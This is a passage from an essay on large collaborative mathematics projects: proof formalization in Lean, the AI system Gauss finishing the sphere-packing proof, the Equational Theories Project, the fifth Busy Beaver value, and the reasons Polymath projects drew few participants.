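Other projects have lasted much longer. Projects recorded participation differently, so the numbers of people in the table are only roughly comparable.

| Project | Proof to check | Period | People | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyspeck | Kepler conjecture on packing spheres | Jan 2003–Aug 2014 | Large international team | Hales |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | A theorem of Clausen and Scholze | Finished 2022 | 18 authors of the code | Commelin and Topaz listed first |
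| PFR | 33-page paper by four mathematicians | Nov–Dec 2023 | At least 17 | Tao, with Dillies |
| Prime number theorem | A classical theorem and related results | From Jan 2024 | 30 authors of pull requests | Kontorovich and Tao |
| Carleson's theorem | A generalization proved in 2023 | June 2024–July 2025 | 13 main contributors | van Doorn |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Viazovska's proof of 2016 | Mar 2024–Feb 2026 | About 17, then an AI system | Birkbeck, Hariharan, Lee and Mehta |
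| Fermat's Last Theorem | Reduction to results of the 1980s | Ongoing | – | Buzzard |

In 1998, Thomas Hales proved that equal spheres in three-dimensional space cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid shops use to stack oranges. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), he started the Flyspeck project to convince the world that his proof was correct, whereas Peter Scholze wanted the Liquid Tensor Experiment to convince himself. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) recounts that Hales announced Flyspeck in January 2003 and that a 2009 conference in Hanoi turned it into a large international collaboration. The finished proof combines work in two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle.

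Flyspeck also needed someone to rewrite the argument before others could share the work. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) explains that the written part of the proof had changed substantially to suit the project, so that its assumptions matched the mathematics already available in HOL Light. Hales later published a preparatory book subtitled "a blueprint for formal proofs", which *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) cites.

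The Liquid Tensor Experiment relied less on central planning. Buzzard told Tao that its participants had no task lists and mostly talked among themselves about what to do next. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) lists 18 authors for the experiment's code in its references, headed by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz. So a project can succeed without Tao's way of allocating tasks, although 18 people who know one another's work may need less structure than a crowd of strangers.

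Carleson's theorem, from 1966, is about when a Fourier series, an infinite sum of simple waves, converges to the function it is meant to represent. *Lessons from the Carleson project* (van Doorn, 2026) reports that a group in Bonn proved a generalization in 2023 and that a community project formalized it between June 2024 and July 2025. The project had 13 main contributors, according to a talk abstract from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). An outline of the project's paper, *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*, says that van Doorn was responsible for the lemma statements. Putting one person in charge of the statements makes it easier to keep them consistent, but everybody else has to wait for that person to write or correct them. The new definitions that appear in the final theorems are in a single file, which is what a reader needs to verify the statements, according to Reservoir's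 *Formalization of a generalized Carleson's theorem*.

The project on the prime number theorem, which says roughly how common primes are among large numbers, provides the best data on how concentrated the work was. Alex Kontorovich and Tao launched it in January 2024. *PrimeNumberTheoremAnd*, a snapshot by Ecosyste.ms, which collects statistics on software projects, shows 331 pull requests from 30 people. Kontorovich submitted 84 of them, or a quarter. The three most active people, a tenth of the contributors, submitted 44%, and the least active half submitted 8%.

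In four of the five Polymath projects that Gargiulo and colleagues studied, the most active tenth wrote about 80% of the posts. The work on the prime number theorem therefore seems less concentrated, as one would expect if automatic checking lets more people do a substantial share. But pull requests and posts measure different things. A pull request may contain one line or a thousand, and 75 of the 331 had not been merged when the snapshot was taken. The pull request count also omits planning on the forum, while the Polymath count includes each of the leader's summaries as a post.

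Having many contributors did not make this project fast. Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend had been making slow progress on the remaining goals. A smaller group at a workshop then worked eight hours a day and finished in five days what the volunteers had not finished in months, after which Kontorovich added the last step himself.

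The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is the most ambitious project in the table. SPP 2026's *Formalizations in LEAN* reports that Buzzard received a five-year grant for it, and that it aims only to reduce the theorem to major results from the 1980s. The repository description in Ecosyste.ms' *flt* still lists the formalization as ongoing.

All these projects divided the work of checking an argument that one person or a small group had already found. Four people proved PFR before 17 or more helped to check it. In Lorge and Solomon's model, sharing helps most with a problem like formalization, which has many stages, each of which someone in the group can probably clear. The projects show that strangers can build a long, intricate argument together without one person checking every line. Kowalski had still checked every line of the 163-page draft of Polymath8. The projects do not test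 whether the group could have cleared a stage that required a new idea.

### Errors and shortcuts

Formalizing sometimes leads people to correct or improve the mathematics. In October 2023, while formalizing an earlier paper of his own, Tao (2023) found that one of its arguments used the expression

½ log((n − 1)/(n − k − 1)),

which involves dividing by zero when n = 3 and k = 2. The problem affected only small values of n, and he could fix it by changing some numerical constants. Tao had found this mistake on his own, but the Carleson project exposed similar ones as a group. Its outline lists a lemma that needed an extra hypothesis and an estimate in which a radius had to double. According to the *Carleson Blueprint*, many contributors made minor corrections, modifications and extensions as they worked. These were repairs to details, and the theorems survived them.

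The improvements were often just as local. One of the last PFR tasks was a lemma that Tao had suggested proving by either a routine induction or some more advanced algebra. Topaz recognized that a standard fact about linear maps, already in Lean's library, would do, and submitted a proof about 25 minutes later. Gouëzel likewise found a theorem about groups in the library that let him avoid some awkward linear algebra. Gowers had hoped that a crowd would pool this kind of varied knowledge, and here it saved hours but did not supply a missing idea.

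A project may also choose a different proof because it is easier to formalize. The sphere-packing team used a newer proof by Seewoo Lee for two crucial inequalities, and it replaced the usual proof of one standard result because Lean's library lacked the tools for integration. The final code therefore confirms the theorem, but not every step of Maryna Viazovska's original paper.

### What Gauss finished

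AI systems have recently taken over much of this work. In September 2025 the start-up Math, Inc. announced that its AI system Gauss had formalized the strong prime number theorem, a version with a tighter limit on the error. The code has about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions. Math, Inc. says that Gauss produced most of the statements and proofs in a few weeks, while human experts reviewed key lemmas and provided "targeted" scaffolding, meaning partial outlines for the system to fill in. Poiroux (2025) invited comments from the Lean community in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*. One early reply praised the work, and another noted the "monster" length of some proofs.

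Sphere packing allows a clearer before-and-after comparison because an open project was already well advanced. In 2016 Viazovska proved that no packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions is denser than the E8 packing, which fills π⁴/384 of space, or about 25%. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown in 2003 that any function with certain properties gives an upper limit on the density. Viazovska's decisive idea was a way to construct such a function whose limit equals the density of E8.

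Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska launched the formalization in March 2024. Anyone could contribute, according to the project's page, *Formalising Sphere Packing in Lean*. Participants wrote the blueprint, the definitions, the statement of the main theorem and much of the supporting theory, but had not proved two essential symmetries of Viazovska's function. Starting from this work, Gauss completed the proof in five days in February 2026, as Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*. The code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and a clean-up then cut it to 60,000.

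According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), the human team had expected to need another six months. Gauss took five days, about a thirty-sixth of that time, but the comparison exaggerates the difference in labour because volunteers with other jobs do not work on a project every day. Kontorovich's workshop also took five days to finish what weekend volunteers had been doing slowly, so some of Gauss's speed may come from working without interruption.

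The accounts also differ on how much Gauss did unaided. In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. says that the company had used the eight-dimensional proof as a test and that the system suddenly produced the whole formalization. EPFL, the university where the project began, describes a smaller role in *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, saying that Gauss helped to complete certain intermediate steps. The paper by Hariharan and colleagues, including Poiroux, is more specific. It states that Gauss directly used the human-written code and blueprint, and it credits Gauss with the missing symmetries and a general theorem that the blueprint had mentioned but the main proof did not strictly need.

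The code was correct but hard to reuse. Gauss wrote some proofs that ran to hundreds of lines, repeated patterns instead of turning them into general lemmas, and proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. Hariharan and colleagues found that generating the proof had been easier than reducing it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. Reusability mattered because the participants had never doubted Viazovska's theorem and, as Avigad (2026) explains in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, wanted to understand her results better and build libraries for later work. They had also planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the formalization. Hariharan said the team was "very surprised", since Math, Inc. had shown it partial results in the autumn of 2025 and then stopped communicating. The two groups now work together, and the participants are bringing the code up to the standard of Lean's library.

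Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional case, which Viazovska had proved with four colleagues. This took two weeks, by the company's account, and produced about 120,000 lines of code. Poiroux said that this time Gauss received only the paper. If so, it no longer needed people to write a blueprint, which had been the most specialized human job in PFR. But Gauss had just finished the eight-dimensional case, and it is unclear from Poiroux's remark whether it could reuse any of that code. He also said that Lean still lacks the basic definitions and results for many areas of mathematics, so Gauss could not yet formalize proofs in those areas.

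People still have to check that the final theorem is stated correctly. In the eight-dimensional case, people had written the main statement and its definitions before Gauss began, so a reader who understands those few dozen lines can trust the result without reading the other 60,000. For the strong prime number theorem, Gauss wrote most of the statements as well as the proofs, so a reader has to check those statements for the kind of mistake Massot caught in Tao's.

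## Can a crowd with automatic checking find new mathematics?

The Equational Theories Project used Lean on questions whose answers nobody knew. Tao launched it on 25 September 2024, according to ecosyste.ms' *Equational theories project*, which copies the project's own description. By 14 April 2025, more than fifty contributors had settled all 22,028,942 questions in its main goal. Bolan and colleagues call it a pilot and say the organizers chose the topic partly because it suited crowds and computers.

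### Laws, implications and counterexamples

A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the same set. Mathematicians write the combination of x and y as x ◇ y. Whole numbers with addition form a magma, but the operation need not follow any familiar rule, and any filled-in multiplication table defines one. An equational law is an equation that must hold whichever members replace its letters. The commutative law is x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and the associative law is x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z.

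There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, if laws that differ only in the names of the letters or in which side comes first count as one. In the project's numbering, the commutative law is E43 and the associative law is E4512. Law A implies law B if every magma that satisfies A also satisfies B. The project set out to decide this for all 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws.

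Some implications take one line to prove. If a magma satisfies x ◇ x = y ◇ z for all x, y and z (E41), then y ◇ z and z ◇ y both equal x ◇ x, so E41 implies the commutative law, y ◇ z = z ◇ y.

To show that one law does not imply another, one needs a magma that satisfies the first but not the second. In rock, paper, scissors, let x ◇ y be whichever of x and y wins, and let x ◇ x = x. The order of the players does not matter, so this magma is commutative. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors = paper ◇ scissors = scissors, whereas rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) = rock ◇ scissors = rock. The commutative law therefore does not imply the associative law.

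Every true implication can be proved by rewriting one side of the target law, using the known law at each step, until it becomes the other side. But no procedure can decide for every pair of laws whether such a proof exists, so nobody could be sure at the start that the project would finish.

### How 22 million questions shrank

Participants had to prove only a small fraction of the answers separately. The totals in the table come from Bolan and colleagues and include the 4,694 cases in which a law implies itself.

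| | True implications | False implications |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8,178,279 | 13,855,357 |
| Formalized directly in Lean | 10,657 | 586,925 |
| Share formalized directly | 0.13% | 4.2% |

The other answers follow from these by logic. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. If A implies B but not C, then B cannot imply C. Participants also used the mirror image of each law, formed by reversing every product so that x ◇ y becomes y ◇ x. If A implies B, then the mirror image of A implies the mirror image of B, which saved about half the work.

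Most of the true implications hold for an uninteresting reason. The law x = y ◇ z, for example, makes every member x equal to the same product, so the magma can have only one member. The project found 1,496 laws with this effect. A magma with one member satisfies every law, so each of these 1,496 laws implies all 4,694. That accounts for 7,022,224 implications, or 86% of the true ones.

Automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs, found enough of the remaining true implications for the rest to follow. Participants mainly used Vampire and Prover9. These programs can contain bugs, so participants converted their output into Lean proofs. Even a program that only rewrote one law using another found about 15,000 implications, from which about four million more followed.

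False implications required magmas, and a single magma can refute a great many at once. One that satisfies 100 of the laws and fails the other 4,594 refutes 459,400 implications. Participants had a computer test all 4.3 billion or so multiplication tables with two to four members, which took 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of these magmas refuted 13,632,566 implications, about 98% of the false ones. (The paper gives the share as 96.3%, which does not fit its own totals.)

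The same search was impossible for magmas with five members, because there are about 3 × 10^17 tables. Participants instead tried families of magmas with a convenient formula. For example, take the remainders on division by 11 and let x ◇ y = x + 7y. This satisfies the law

x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y),

which is E1286. Working outwards from the innermost bracket gives x + 7y, then 8x + 7y, then 8x + 14y, and finally 56x + 99y, which leaves the same remainder as x because 55 and 99 are multiples of 11. But 1 ◇ 1 = 8, so E1286 does not imply x = x ◇ x. No table with four or fewer members could have shown this, because apart from the one-member magma, the smallest that satisfies E1286 has seven.

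The answers were also regular enough for a small neural network to predict most of them. Participants trained one on 0.5% of the pairs, and it was right on 98.9% of the pairs in the test set, compared with about 63% for always answering "false". At that accuracy, it would still make about 240,000 mistakes in 22 million answers, and it produced no proofs.

### Automatic allocation of tasks

In the PFR project, Tao kept the list of tasks and recorded by hand who had claimed each one. The new project automated this work. An organizer posted a task, and a contributor claimed it by leaving a comment and could later give it back. The software let only one person hold a task at a time, moved tasks between columns on a public board, and ran Lean on the submitted code. The project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the system.

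Participants could not work from a blueprint, as those in the PFR project had, because there were no known proofs to split up. Instead, they built a website that showed which implications were still open, and anyone could pick some and try a method on them. On another page, people could enter a multiplication table, see which laws it satisfied, and get instructions for submitting it if it settled an open question. Someone with an idea could therefore test it without asking an organizer or understanding what anyone else was doing.

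This openness attracted a varied group. At least five of the paper's 34 authors list no institution, and others work in industry or were still students. The mathematics required little beyond a general familiarity with abstract algebra. One late arrival told the others about canonization, a technique the early participants had not known. It converts each expression into a standard form, which shows whether two expressions must be equal.

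Even with the software, the organizers had much to do. They created the tasks, welcomed newcomers, helped people who were stuck and reviewed the definitions, because Lean cannot check whether a definition is the intended one. Bolan and colleagues compare the role to that of a principal investigator and senior postdocs in a large experiment. They think the project started with too few people in that role. As a result, participants developed a theory of "free magmas" in Lean before they noticed that Lean's library already had one, and by then their own version was not worth replacing.

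### The hard remainder

By 16 October 2024, three weeks after the launch and a tenth of the way through the project, only 362 implications were still unknown, less than 0.002% of the total. On 10 November, Tao reported in *713, 1289, 1447* (2024) that two were still unknown, not counting mirror images, and that he was writing up a possible proof for one of them. Another 61 had informal proofs but no Lean proofs. The project took five more months to finish.

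Bolan and colleagues estimate that perhaps two dozen of the false implications needed delicate constructions of their own. Many of these were versions of what they call the greedy method, which builds an infinite multiplication table one entry at a time. One of their simpler examples shows that the law

x = y ◇ (y ◇ (x ◇ y))

does not imply x ◇ (x ◇ x) = (x ◇ x) ◇ x. The construction starts with four entries: 0 ◇ 0 = 1, 0 ◇ 1 = 2, 1 ◇ 0 = 3 and 0 ◇ 2 = 0. These already break the target law, because 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 0) is 2 and (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 0 is 3. One then fills in the other entries in turn. Each gets a brand-new member as its value, unless the law has already forced a different one.

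The law may later force two values on the same entry. Suppose that x ◇ y and z ◇ y both equal w, but x and z are different. The law then requires y ◇ (y ◇ w) to equal both x and z. To prevent this, one adds a rule that x ◇ y and z ◇ y must differ whenever x and z do. In this case, that rule and one other are enough. In harder cases, each new rule can cause new conflicts, and the list of rules may never end.

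Computers could find the rules that a law made unavoidable. But some constructions also needed what the authors call "inspired" rules, which the law did not require but which avoided whole classes of conflict. Participants could not fully automate guessing these rules, though they used automated provers to test the guesses, since a rule is useless if it makes the target law true. People also made many mistakes checking greedy constructions by hand. In a master's thesis on the project, Petracci describes how formalizing the proof that E1516 does not imply E255, one of the last two cases in November, exposed errors in the informal version.

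### E1729 and E817

The last implication to fall was from

x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y),

which is E1729, to x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)), which is E817. Srinivas (2024), in *About 1729 vs 817*, described a few days of attempts with a general-purpose logic solver that had produced only what he called rather trivial insights, for instance that a counterexample could be neither commutative nor associative.

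The approach that worked uses the special role of squares, members of the form y ◇ y, in the law. E1729 says that multiplying any x by y on the left, then by y on the right, then by y ◇ y on the left gives x again. Equational Theories' *Equation 1729*, a chapter of the project's blueprint, deduces from this that if y is a square, multiplication by y on either side is reversible. Participants therefore fixed the multiplication table for the squares first. They then added infinitely many other members and used a greedy construction to fill in the products involving them.

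This proof existed on paper well before Lean checked it. In March 2025, Tao divided the formalization into tasks and invited people to claim them (Tao 2025, *Crowdsourcing the proof of 1729 != 817*). Srinivas was already working on the opening theorem, and Bernhard Reinke finished one task within three days. But by the end of the month, Tao had completed at least five of the others himself. When he realized that one of the two remaining tasks was "rather massive", he split off three small pieces for people who knew Lean's library but not the argument.

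Formalizing the proof meant checking that each step of the construction could extend four functions at once while preserving nine conditions. Tao found many slips in the blueprint, including places where it confused left and right multiplication, and discovered that the argument needed an extra condition. The finished proof is just over 4,000 lines of Lean. Several people wrote parts of it, but judging by the thread, they worked more like a small research team than a crowd of fifty.

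It is harder to say who found each of the difficult constructions. A companion document to the paper lists every author's contributions, but its standard headings do not identify who had a particular idea. The discussion threads give more detail. In them, Tao writes up one of the last two cases, and another participant, Bruno Le Floch, credits Tao with a "gigantic" example for the law E1518. The threads also show a small group of others, including Le Floch, Matthew Bolan and Pace Nielsen, returning repeatedly to the hardest laws. Nielsen, a mathematician at Brigham Young University, had been one of the six authors of the Polymath14 paper.

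### A question the crowd left open

During the project, participants added a second goal, which was to decide the same implications for finite magmas only. Some implications that fail in general become true in this setting, because a finite magma leaves no room for the infinite constructions that refute them. There are at least 820 such cases. Participants settled every finite implication except one and its mirror image. The open question is whether, in a finite magma,

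x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) (E677)

implies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x (E255).

Tao (2024), in *FINITE*, opened a thread on 5 December on whether E677 implies E255. Two days later, Jose Brox posted a computer proof that it does under an additional assumption about right multiplication. Tao asked for a human-readable version because it might show what a counterexample would have to look like. Bolan extracted the main idea within an hour, and Tao simplified it six minutes later.

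By E677, for any y, every member x equals y ◇ z for some z. In a finite magma, multiplying different members by y on the left must therefore give different results, so one can cancel y from the left of an equation. Now suppose that a given x has some y with y ◇ x = x. E677 becomes x = y ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ y)). Since x is also y ◇ x, cancelling y gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ y). Putting x in place of y in E677 gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)). Equating the last two expressions for x and cancelling x twice gives y = (x ◇ x) ◇ x. Multiplying by x on the right then gives ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x = y ◇ x = x, which is E255. A finite counterexample must therefore contain an x for which no y satisfies y ◇ x = x.

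This was the kind of collaboration Gowers had hoped for, with three people and a computer improving on one another's work in a day. It made the question much clearer but did not answer it. Methods that had worked on other laws failed here. Le Floch and Nielsen showed that a large class of formulas like x + 7y could not supply a counterexample. Douglas McNeil, one of the authors without an institutional affiliation, tried altering a few entries of known examples and using a solver to repair the rest, but examples of E677 were too rare and too rigid for this to work. Several apparent proofs that the implication was true came from errors in how participants had typed the question into a prover.

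Bolan and colleagues still listed the question as open in December 2025 and tentatively guessed that a counterexample exists. A handful of people kept working on it. Rudi Schneider wrote a specialized search program and kept a database of magmas that satisfy E677. Reinke and Le Floch used combinatorial designs (arrangements of objects in overlapping groups) to combine small examples into larger ones. By mid-January 2026 they knew of examples with about 40 of the possible sizes up to 100. At the end of February, nobody in the thread had a proof or a counterexample.

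### The fifth busy beaver

The Busy Beaver Challenge, another open online project, also had to settle every case in an enormous list. Its subject is the Turing machine, a very simple kind of computer that moves along an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, the machine's current state and the symbol in front of it determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. This machine has two states, A and B:

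| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, enter B | Write 1, move left, enter B |
| B | Write 1, move left, enter A | Write 1, move right, halt |

This two-state machine halts after six steps when started in state A on a tape of 0s. The Busy Beaver value BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine of this kind can take before halting. No two-state machine that halts takes more than six steps, so BB(2) is 6. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced BB in 1962 as a simple example of a function that no computer program can calculate for every n.

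*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that BB(5) = 47,176,870. This was the first new Busy Beaver value in over 40 years and the first to be formally verified. Around 1990, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that runs for exactly this many steps. The challenge was to show that every other five-state machine either stops by then or never stops.

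A table for five states has ten entries. Each entry has two possible symbols to write, two directions and six outcomes (five states or halting), so there are 24^10 possible tables, or about 63 trillion. Most do not need separate treatment, because a machine may never use some of its entries, and tables that differ only in unused entries behave identically. The proof examines 181,385,789 machines and decides whether each one halts.

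Running a machine for long enough will show that it halts, if it does, but proving that it runs forever takes an argument. The easiest cases return to an earlier arrangement of tape, position and state, or repeat the same moves further and further along the blank tape. For others, one can describe a set of arrangements that includes the starting one and show that the machine never leaves the set or halts within it. A program can search for such descriptions and apply each successful method to millions of machines, much as one small magma refuted thousands of implications.

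Here too, a few cases were hard to settle. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, published a list of 43 machines that his program could not decide. Two of them, Skelet 1 and Skelet 17, were among the last that participants settled. Skelet 1 eventually repeats itself, but it takes so long to do so that Shawn Ligocki and Pavel Kropitz had to devise a way to speed up the simulation. Chris Xu worked out a separate proof for Skelet 17.

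A contributor known only as mxdys then wrote the complete proof in Coq, building on methods others developed. (Two other names on the paper, savask and Iijil, also appear to be pseudonyms.) Coq checked the proof, so nobody needed to know who mxdys was to accept the result, but the community still depended on one person with the skill and patience to put everything together.

### What was new

The Equational Theories Project and the Busy Beaver Challenge both produced new knowledge, which formalizing a known proof does not. In each case the organizers could list all the questions on the first day, so nobody had to find a way to divide the work. A failed approach could also be useful elsewhere. Someone whose method failed on E1729 could try it on hundreds of other laws, whereas there was no other problem on which to try most of the ideas that failed to prove Erdős's discrepancy conjecture.

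Complete coverage also turned up objects that people might not have thought to look for. *The Latent Space of Equational Theories* (2026) makes this case for the approach with two laws it calls Asterix and Obelix. Asterix implies Obelix in every finite magma but not in every infinite one, and both laws had been largely unexplored. Participants also noticed that finite magmas satisfying the law E1485 always seem to have n² or 2n² members for some whole number n, but they could not prove it. While trying to build counterexamples, they adapted cohomology, a standard tool for constructing larger groups from smaller ones, to magmas.

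These discoveries are real, though nobody has yet shown that they matter much outside the subject. They came from people who looked closely at particular laws, often because the automatic methods had failed. Bolan and colleagues suspect that running automated provers so early may have prevented some interesting human proofs, since people had no reason to think about an implication that a computer had already settled. They had developed an elaborate theory of the law E854 before somebody found finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary, and the theory would probably not exist if the counterexamples had come first.

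A side project on longer laws followed a similar course. Its participants searched for single laws that completely describe division in a group, among the 298,012,537 laws that use the operation up to eight times. Simple tests left 213 candidates, all of which use the operation eight times. Prover9 confirmed 179 of them, and participants showed that another 21 work at least for finite magmas. For the remaining 13, participants ran searches of up to ten hours each and found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

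## What kept the number of useful participants small?

The Equational Theories Project had more than fifty contributors, which is a lot for a mathematics paper but very few for an open project on the internet. Why so few people took part matters for AI. If career concerns and fear of embarrassment kept people away, a population of AI researchers could be far larger than any Polymath crowd, because copies of an AI system would not need tenure or worry about looking foolish. But the copies would still have to read one another's work, and adding more copies would not supply knowledge that they all lacked.

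### Understanding the whole argument

Gowers gave his own explanation on 24 March 2009, two weeks after he announced the proof in Polymath1, and Michael Nielsen quotes it at length in *On scaling up the Polymath project*. Gowers had hoped that many people would make small contributions, but had not thought through the fact that "even to make a small contribution one must understand the big picture". He wasn't sure whether this was true of any large mathematical collaboration or only of the way he had organized this one. Open-source programmers seemed to manage without understanding the big picture, although a proof is in many ways like a program. Both have a clear goal, consist of steps that obey strict rules, and split into parts that people can use without examining how they work.

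Nielsen replied that a programmer who joins a project needs to understand only the current code, and often only a small part of it. Newcomers to Polymath1 also had to follow much of the discussion, because the results were mixed up with accounts of how people had reached them. He had made a similar point in February, observing that someone who joins a chess game late needs to know only the current position. Polymath1 had a wiki for settled material, but Barany found that participants used it less in their ongoing research than they might have. Nielsen also suggested something like a bug tracker, a public list of small faults from which a new programmer can pick one to fix. The Equational Theories Project later had a task board that served much the same purpose.

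Even a well-organized project may require knowledge that few people have. Two contributors to Polymath's retrospective on prime gaps had only watched the project. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate at the University of Memphis, studied the background in a weekly seminar with his classmates but stayed quiet because he had nothing to contribute. David Roberts, a postdoctoral fellow in another area of mathematics, was "totally nonplussed" by Zhang's preprint. The participants' explanations made the ideas much clearer to him, but he still felt as if he were watching other people build an engine he could never have built himself.

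The knowledge barrier depends partly on how a problem divides. Sutherland, for example, could work on narrow tuples without being an expert in the rest of the proof. In a comment on Gowers's original proposal, quoted in Quanta Magazine (2026), Tao recommended problems that produce simpler sub-problems for people to work on in parallel. Gowers wanted to test a problem that did not divide easily, and that choice probably reduced the number of participants.

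### Twenty comments a day

Gowers and Nielsen's *Nature* article, excerpted by Open Access News, reports about 800 substantive comments in Polymath1 over 37 days, totaling 170,000 words. That is about 22 comments and 4,600 words a day. Most people could read that much ordinary prose in twenty minutes, but mathematics takes longer. If each comment took five minutes to follow, keeping up would take nearly two hours a day. If ten times as many people commented at the same rate, it would take 18 hours a day.

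Each new participant adds to what everyone else has to read. If the group doubles and everybody reads everything, each person has twice as much to read and the group spends four times as long reading in total. Nielsen compared this to Brooks' law, the observation that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. He guessed that Polymath1 was close to the point where people would spend all their time following the conversation, and already past it for some who would have liked to take part.

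Polymath8 was busier still, with about fifty comments a day at its peak. Gergely Harcos, a mathematician at the Alfréd Rényi Institute who prefers to check every line, found it hard just to catch up. Kowalski often had trouble concentrating on a free-for-all blog discussion for more than a few days.

Summaries helped. Blogs arrange comments by time instead of topic, so Polymath1's participants kept writing digests of what had happened in each line of discussion. In Polymath8, Morrison periodically replaced a long thread with a new post that summarized progress. But a summary saves other people time only if its author has read and understood the original comments, so much of the reading falls to whoever runs the project.

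### Finding people to run the projects

Running a project takes a lot of time from the people best able to do it. The first phase of Polymath8 occupied Tao for several months, and he shelved a long research project of his own as Polymath8 grew. The hosts of Polymath1 could also write faster than others could read. Barany quotes one participant who found it "awfully tough to keep up with a certain pair of powerhouses" (Gowers and Tao).

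Hosts also have to attract people. In Browne's Inverse article *A puzzle went unsolved for 80 years*, Gowers said that it was hard to get others to take part, so a project tended to need someone with a high profile on social media, which limited the number of projects.

Several people can share the work of hosting, as Morrison and Tao did when they ran separate threads on different parts of the prime gaps problem. But someone still had to see how the parts fitted together. A good host is not enough, since Polymath5 and Polymath7 stalled even with Gowers and Tao as hosts.

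### Credit and careers

In his original proposal, Gowers thought that openness would solve the problem of credit. Mathematicians usually keep a good idea to themselves in case somebody else uses it to finish the proof first. Gowers argued, in a passage that Michael Nielsen quotes, that on a public blog they would be afraid not to share it, because someone else might post it first. The blog would record who had contributed what, even if the paper appeared under a pseudonym.

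A public record does not help much if employers don't read it. Pace Nielsen joined Polymath8 as an assistant professor without tenure, and he accepted beforehand that his time on it might not count toward tenure. Even if the project's acknowledgements listed him as a participant, he could not be sure that his tenure committee would count this as co-authorship. He was happy for the fictional D. H. J. Polymath to receive all the credit for the second phase, but he considered himself a co-author and wanted to take ownership of his part.

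Maynard, who had no permanent job at the time, likewise expected that hiring committees might give him little credit because they would find it hard to judge what he had contributed. He accepted this because the project interested him and was closely related to his earlier work, and he made sure to continue with other research. He had also already made a major discovery, so he was taking a smaller risk than a young mathematician who had not.

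Listing real names would help, but somebody would have to decide whose names to include. Pace Nielsen pointed out that Polymath projects have no manager to make this decision and that contributions range from a passing comment to months of work. (The journal that published the retrospective insisted on real names, although the participants had planned to use the pseudonym.)

These accounts show that credit was a concern for junior mathematicians, but they come from people who joined anyway. Nobody knows how many stayed away for this reason. Established professors had less to lose, yet few of them took an active part. Some colleagues of Harcos, who was no longer a junior mathematician, thought a pseudonymous paper did not deserve much effort, but he found that people paid far more attention to his work on Polymath8 than to his other research. Kowalski's reservations were about the format,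 which did not suit the way he worked.

### Making mistakes in public

Many of Pace Nielsen's colleagues told him they were impressed by his bravery. He had not realized how many people were reading his comments, including the mistaken ones. Sutherland wished more than once that he could retract something, and Michel described a "vertiginous" feeling that any mathematician in the world could see his mistakes forever. Harcos posted several proofs of an inequality before finding out it was false. In Polymath1, the software made this exposure worse because only the hosts could edit a comment after it was posted.

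Maynard hadn't realized how public the discussion was, and he thought this was fortunate because not knowing made him more willing to post. Some of his half-formed ideas now seemed stupid to him, but he believed others had been more useful than polished versions posted a few days later would have been. Fear of error can therefore make people contribute less even if it doesn't stop them from joining.

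Most of those who described this fear also said that it faded, but again, they are the people who persevered. Kalai told Browne that putting half-baked ideas in front of everybody doesn't work for everyone. But a written discussion gives people more time to think than a meeting does, as Prospect's *go figure* points out, so some may find it less intimidating than speaking in a room full of experts.

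### Losing momentum

Michael Nielsen thought Polymath1 was small partly because it finished so quickly. He compared it with Linux, the open-source operating system, which eventually had several thousand contributors. Six months after its announcement, Linux had only 196 people on its activists' mailing list, and most of them were only watching. Polymath1 reached its result in six weeks, before a large community had time to form.

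Later projects lasted longer but did not grow much. Polymath5 ran for nearly three years, though it was inactive for much of that time, and attracted fewer people than Polymath1. Barany concluded as early as 2010 that the later projects' success had depended on keeping enough people involved.

A simple model shows why interest can collapse quickly. Suppose that a host's post attracts ten comments and that each comment prompts an average of r more, where r is less than 1. The discussion will eventually contain

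10 + 10r + 10r² + … = 10/(1 − r)

comments. That makes 100 if r is 0.9, but only 50 if r is 0.8 and 20 if r is 0.5. A small loss of interest can halve the length of a discussion, and after that it will stop unless the host restarts it.

Polymath8 had a number that measured its progress, and it usually offered several ways to make a small improvement. Maynard found this encouraging, and he could work on the project in short bursts while travelling. According to Sutherland, when one part of the work slowed down, another might speed up. A project with one difficult obstacle has none of these advantages. People may stop commenting because the problem is hard and they have run out of ideas, in which case more publicity would not help much.

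### Small questions on MathOverflow

MathOverflow is a website where people ask and answer research-level mathematics questions. Graduate students and postdocs at Berkeley founded it in 2009, the year of Polymath1. Within about three years it had 16,000 users and 27,000 conversations.

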